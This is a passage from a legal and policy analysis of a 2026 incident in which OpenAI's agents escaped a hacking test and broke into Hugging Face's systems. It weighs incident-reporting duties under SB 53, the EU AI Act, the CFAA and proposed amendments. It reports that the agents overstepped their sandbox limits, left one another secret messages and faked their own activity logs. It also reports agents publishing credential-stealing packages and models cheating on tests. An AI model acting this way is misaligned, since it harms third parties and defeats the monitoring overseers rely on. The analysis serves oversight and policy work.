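That leaves deception, which has three disputed elements. One is whether the agents deceived OpenAI at all. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the agents might simply have used every means available to finish the task. The evidence of deception became stronger in late August, when the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that OpenAI had permitted. The agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Faking the records a developer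 uses to monitor its model is probably deception on any reading.

Sources also disagree about whether the California law's exception for tests applied. The statute excludes only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, whereas OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking inside a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena therefore think the exception arguably did not apply, which fits the wording better than KQED's reading. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading could let a developer avoid reporting a good deal by pointing out that it happened during a test.

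The remaining element, and the hardest to satisfy, is that the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Most improvements in a model's abilities raise that risk a little, and this break-in was far from a disaster that kills 50 people. Someone could reply that people who fear such disasters have been predicting agents that escape, hide their tracks and attack a stranger's servers. But the developer has to decide whether the incident meets this standard before it owes anyone a report, and officials may need the report to decide that themselves.

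California officials concluded that SB 53 did not apply. Jonathan Snow, of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under the law, told legislators on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". METR and Redwood had not yet published their findings. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that legislators did not intend the law to make AI companies report all cybersecurity incidents.

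This limit is reasonable, since officials who receive a report of every stolen password may miss the important ones. But a California Assembly committee had said the reports were meant to ensure that officials track "severe or high-risk events", and this incident was surely one.

Even if California's SB 53 had required a report, the report would have needed only the date, the reason the incident qualified, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a short description. The law also exempts these reports from public-records requests, so the public learned more from OpenAI's voluntary account than it would have from a mandatory report.

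### A report to Brussels

OpenAI reported the break-in to the European Commission's AI Office, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI. The Act therefore seems to have worked where the state laws did not, but it was uncertain whether the Act required the report.

Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents", but the Act defines that term only for AI *systems*. Under the Act, a model is a component, and a system is something built from it for people to use, such as a program that ranks job applicants. Legislators wrote the definition when the bill dealt only with systems, and did not adapt it when they added rules for models after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

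It covers four results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI considers only harm to property plausible in this case, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. No physical objects were damaged, so on a literal reading OpenAI did not have to file a report.

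The Commission has tried to fix this in its guidelines by counting "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, also requires a report if a model's involvement leads directly or indirectly to such a breach.

LawAI argues that "related to the model" covers attacks by the model as well as attacks on it, since one of the Commission's examples is a model that copies its own weights out of a secure environment. The Code also lists cyberattacks among the systemic risks that developers must manage. LawAI's reading fits the purpose of the rules, but the phrase could still be read to cover only attacks on the model. Neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court, and neither defines how bad a breach must be to count as serious.

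The Act may also not have covered the model mainly responsible for the break-in. It generally applies to models that a company has put on the EU market, and OpenAI said it did not intend to release that model. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, went on sale on 9 July, after the incident had begun but before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. Sol's involvement probably brought the incident under the Act, and a useful report would then have to describe the unreleased model as well. If the unreleased model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not reporting the incident.

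OpenAI's handling of other incidents suggests that this uncertainty matters. In May 2026 its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report that incident to the AI Office. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

OpenAI's 2025 letter asked California to treat companies that signed the Code as compliant with state law. This case gives that request some support, because the Code led to a report and SB 53 did not. But the report went to the European Commission, which the Act allows to share such information with governments outside the EU that have made a confidentiality agreement with it. Without such an agreement, the report is of no use to California's emergency officials.

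### Whose intent?

Older law most obviously addressed the break-in itself. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same, "We would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage".

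The difficulty is the word "intentionally". The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) says that a human who knowingly broke in like this would certainly have committed a crime, but that the question is more complex when an agent does it. A model is not a legal person and cannot be convicted, so a prosecutor would have to show that OpenAI or its staff had the intent. The engineers intended the models to hack, and had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent it. But they meant the models to attack targets inside a closed test, and had tried to keep them off the internet.

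*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) raises the same question about Anthropic, whose models entered three organisations' production systems during cybersecurity tests.

In March 2026, federal judge Maxine Chesney ordered the AI company Perplexity to stop using its agent to shop on Amazon for customers. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had violated the CFAA, according to Truth on the Market's *WarGames, Shopping Bots, and the Statute Trap*, and Perplexity appealed. Perplexity's customers had asked the agent to shop on Amazon, and the company kept accessing the site after Amazon told it to stop, whereas nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to enter Hugging Face's systems.

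A prosecutor might instead argue that OpenAI was reckless. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May, before the attack in July. But recklessness is not enough for most CFAA offences. The act does punish people who recklessly damage a computer, but only if they entered it intentionally.

Another LawAI article, *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, calls the argument for applying the act "colorable", meaning that a lawyer could make it seriously. It recommends that prosecutors test the argument and that Congress extend the act to developers and deployers who recklessly cause unauthorized access through AI agents. The proposed extension implies that existing law covers the harm but may not cover the people responsible for it.

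Even a successful prosecution would come after the break-in, and the CFAA does not require anyone to report break-ins. Law enforcement learned of this attack because Hugging Face detected and reported it, according to the legal news site Above the Law. A victim with weaker security might not have noticed the attack.

California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, so a company attacked by an escaped model may have to tell the public about the attack, even though the model's developer does not have to.

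Hugging Face could also consider a negligence claim. In 2024, Van der Merwe and colleagues used a similar accident, a computer worm escaping a test, to illustrate how a developer might become liable. Such a claim could compensate Hugging Face and make developers more careful. But officials would not have learned from it in July how the escape happened or whether it might happen again.

### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

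Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local in September that "this incident would have been covered by SB 1047", the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, because its duties could be triggered in several ways.

The bill's final text, published by the California Legislature, partly supports him. Developers would have had 72 hours to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the attorney general. The definition included a critical failure of the developer's controls and a model acting autonomously without a user's request. Both fit what happened at OpenAI. The definition did not require an injury and had no exception for evaluations.

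But the incident also had to be one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". A critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, or something comparably grave. OpenAI could have argued, as it could under SB 53, that this break-in was too small to show an increased risk of such harm. SB 1047's test was somewhat easier to meet because it did not require a "material" increase. Wiener is probably right about the reporting duty, though he sounds more certain than the bill's wording justifies.

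SB 1047's ban on unreasonable risk and its duty to assess a model before use both exempted using a model only for training or reasonable evaluation. The test was an evaluation, so the ban would probably not have stopped OpenAI from running it.

SB 1047 also required developers to be able to shut a model down. That helps only if the developer knows something is wrong, and OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own test until days after Hugging Face had detected and stopped it. The bill's annual outside audits might have helped more, since an auditor could have asked whether OpenAI's monitoring would notice an escape. In the investigation OpenAI did allow, METR and Redwood agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded to the problem. An auditor working under a statute would have had less reason to accept such limits.

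Newsom's office replied that he had signed SB 53 and that legislators had designed it to be updated. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that they did not regret doing so. Khanna still thought Congress should regulate AI, but Congress had not passed a law that would have covered the incident.

### OpenAI changes its position

Hugging Face's chief executive called on 3 August for a law that would force AI companies to disclose such attacks. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation. The change would require developers to monitor these models for serious incidents and protect them better throughout development. OpenAI was the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

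A year earlier, OpenAI had asked the state to accept European or federal arrangements in place of its own rules. It had also opposed SB 1047, and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. Its position began to change before the break-in became public. In June, it had proposed writing state frontier laws into federal law, but that plan did not address the gap the break-in revealed.

OpenAI's own account, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, acknowledges that the models had reduced safeguards during the test and got past the controls meant to isolate them. It concludes that the whole industry needs stronger safety and cybersecurity standards. Its proposals would require developers, companies that host models, businesses that deploy them and ordinary users to secure the systems they control. Better security everywhere would help, but spreading the duty so widely also draws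 attention away from the company whose test went wrong.

Some observers suspect another motive. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider suggested that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a type of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and was still holding back its largest planned run. The request also carried little risk for OpenAI, since California's legislative session had only days left. OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor its models in training if the amendments failed.

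Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, found OpenAI's account of its support for SB 53 "a little funny" given how the company had behaved at the time. But he welcomed its request for the amendment, because many policymakers still do not realise that a model can be dangerous before its release, and it helps for them to hear this from OpenAI. The amendment is better judged by which incidents it would cover than by the company's motives.

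### Which incidents would a new definition catch?

OpenAI proposed narrowly defining a serious incident as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. This definition closely fits the Hugging Face break-in, but it would exclude events that did not involve breaking into someone else's systems, several of which had already happened.

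The LawAI proposal, *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*, goes much further. Even if no harm followed, a developer would have to report when a model gets around its controls, when a model carries out a cyberattack on its own, or when anyone gains unauthorized access to unreleased weights. The proposal uses events that a developer can observe so that nobody has to decide how much an incident adds to catastrophic risk before reporting it. The table applies the current definition and both proposals to three real incidents and an imagined theft. The results are estimates based on the wording, except for the state's conclusion about Hugging Face.

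| Incident | SB 53 now | OpenAI's definition | LawAI's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | No, according to state officials | Yes | Yes |
| Another unreleased OpenAI model escapes its test environment and posts on GitHub, a code-sharing site | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| An Anthropic model submits visa applications to a real government website instead of a practice copy | No | No | Perhaps, as a near miss |
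| A spy steals an unreleased model's weights and nobody is hurt | No | No | Yes |

LawAI would attach the duty to the developer instead of the model. SB 53 covers only incidents involving a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Public data do not show whether the internal model behind the break-in passed that threshold. As training becomes more efficient, smaller models will probably become just as capable, and the current law would not cover them.

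The proposal would also let the Office of Emergency Services demand records and testimony, add new kinds of incident by regulation, and warn other developers about a shared weakness. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is already investigating the break-in under his general powers, so this part of the proposal would overlap with existing law. But his powers do not let the emergency office order a technical investigation or demand a follow-up report under SB 53.

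Under a wider definition, officials might receive thousands of trivial reports if developers had to file a separate one every time a model got around a control. Earlier in 2026, METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. Arnold and Llerena suggest allowing more time for less urgent incidents and letting companies combine reports. They also warn against tying reports too closely to a company's own risk assessments, because a company could then report less by investigating less. LawAI would therefore require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

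### What has changed so far

California has not yet changed the definition. In September 2026 Newsom signed Senate Bill 813, which creates a framework for approving organisations that check AI systems for safety, and Assembly Bill 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors and rules for their independence. These laws may eventually make outside checks more reliable, but neither widens the list of incidents developers must report.

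California Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, required the state's Government Operations Agency to recommend changes by 16 November. The agency had to consider defining critical safety incidents to cover a range of loss-of-control incidents, including those companies had recently disclosed. It also had to consider mandatory shutdown mechanisms and placing outside reviewers inside AI companies. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

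The agency's recommendations, published on 18 November, include wider incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign any resulting bill.

Federal officials have moved faster, but with less legal force. In October, the White House told developers to disclose incidents immediately but did not specify a penalty. That month, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies also published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during training, Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

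If the federal government and California both make these plans binding, a developer could soon have to report the same escape twice. SB 53's equivalence clause could spare the developer the second report. But under California's current definition, the state could accept a federal rule that doesn't cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face. If California widens its definition first, a federal rule will have to cover such incidents before developers can use it in place of the state's.
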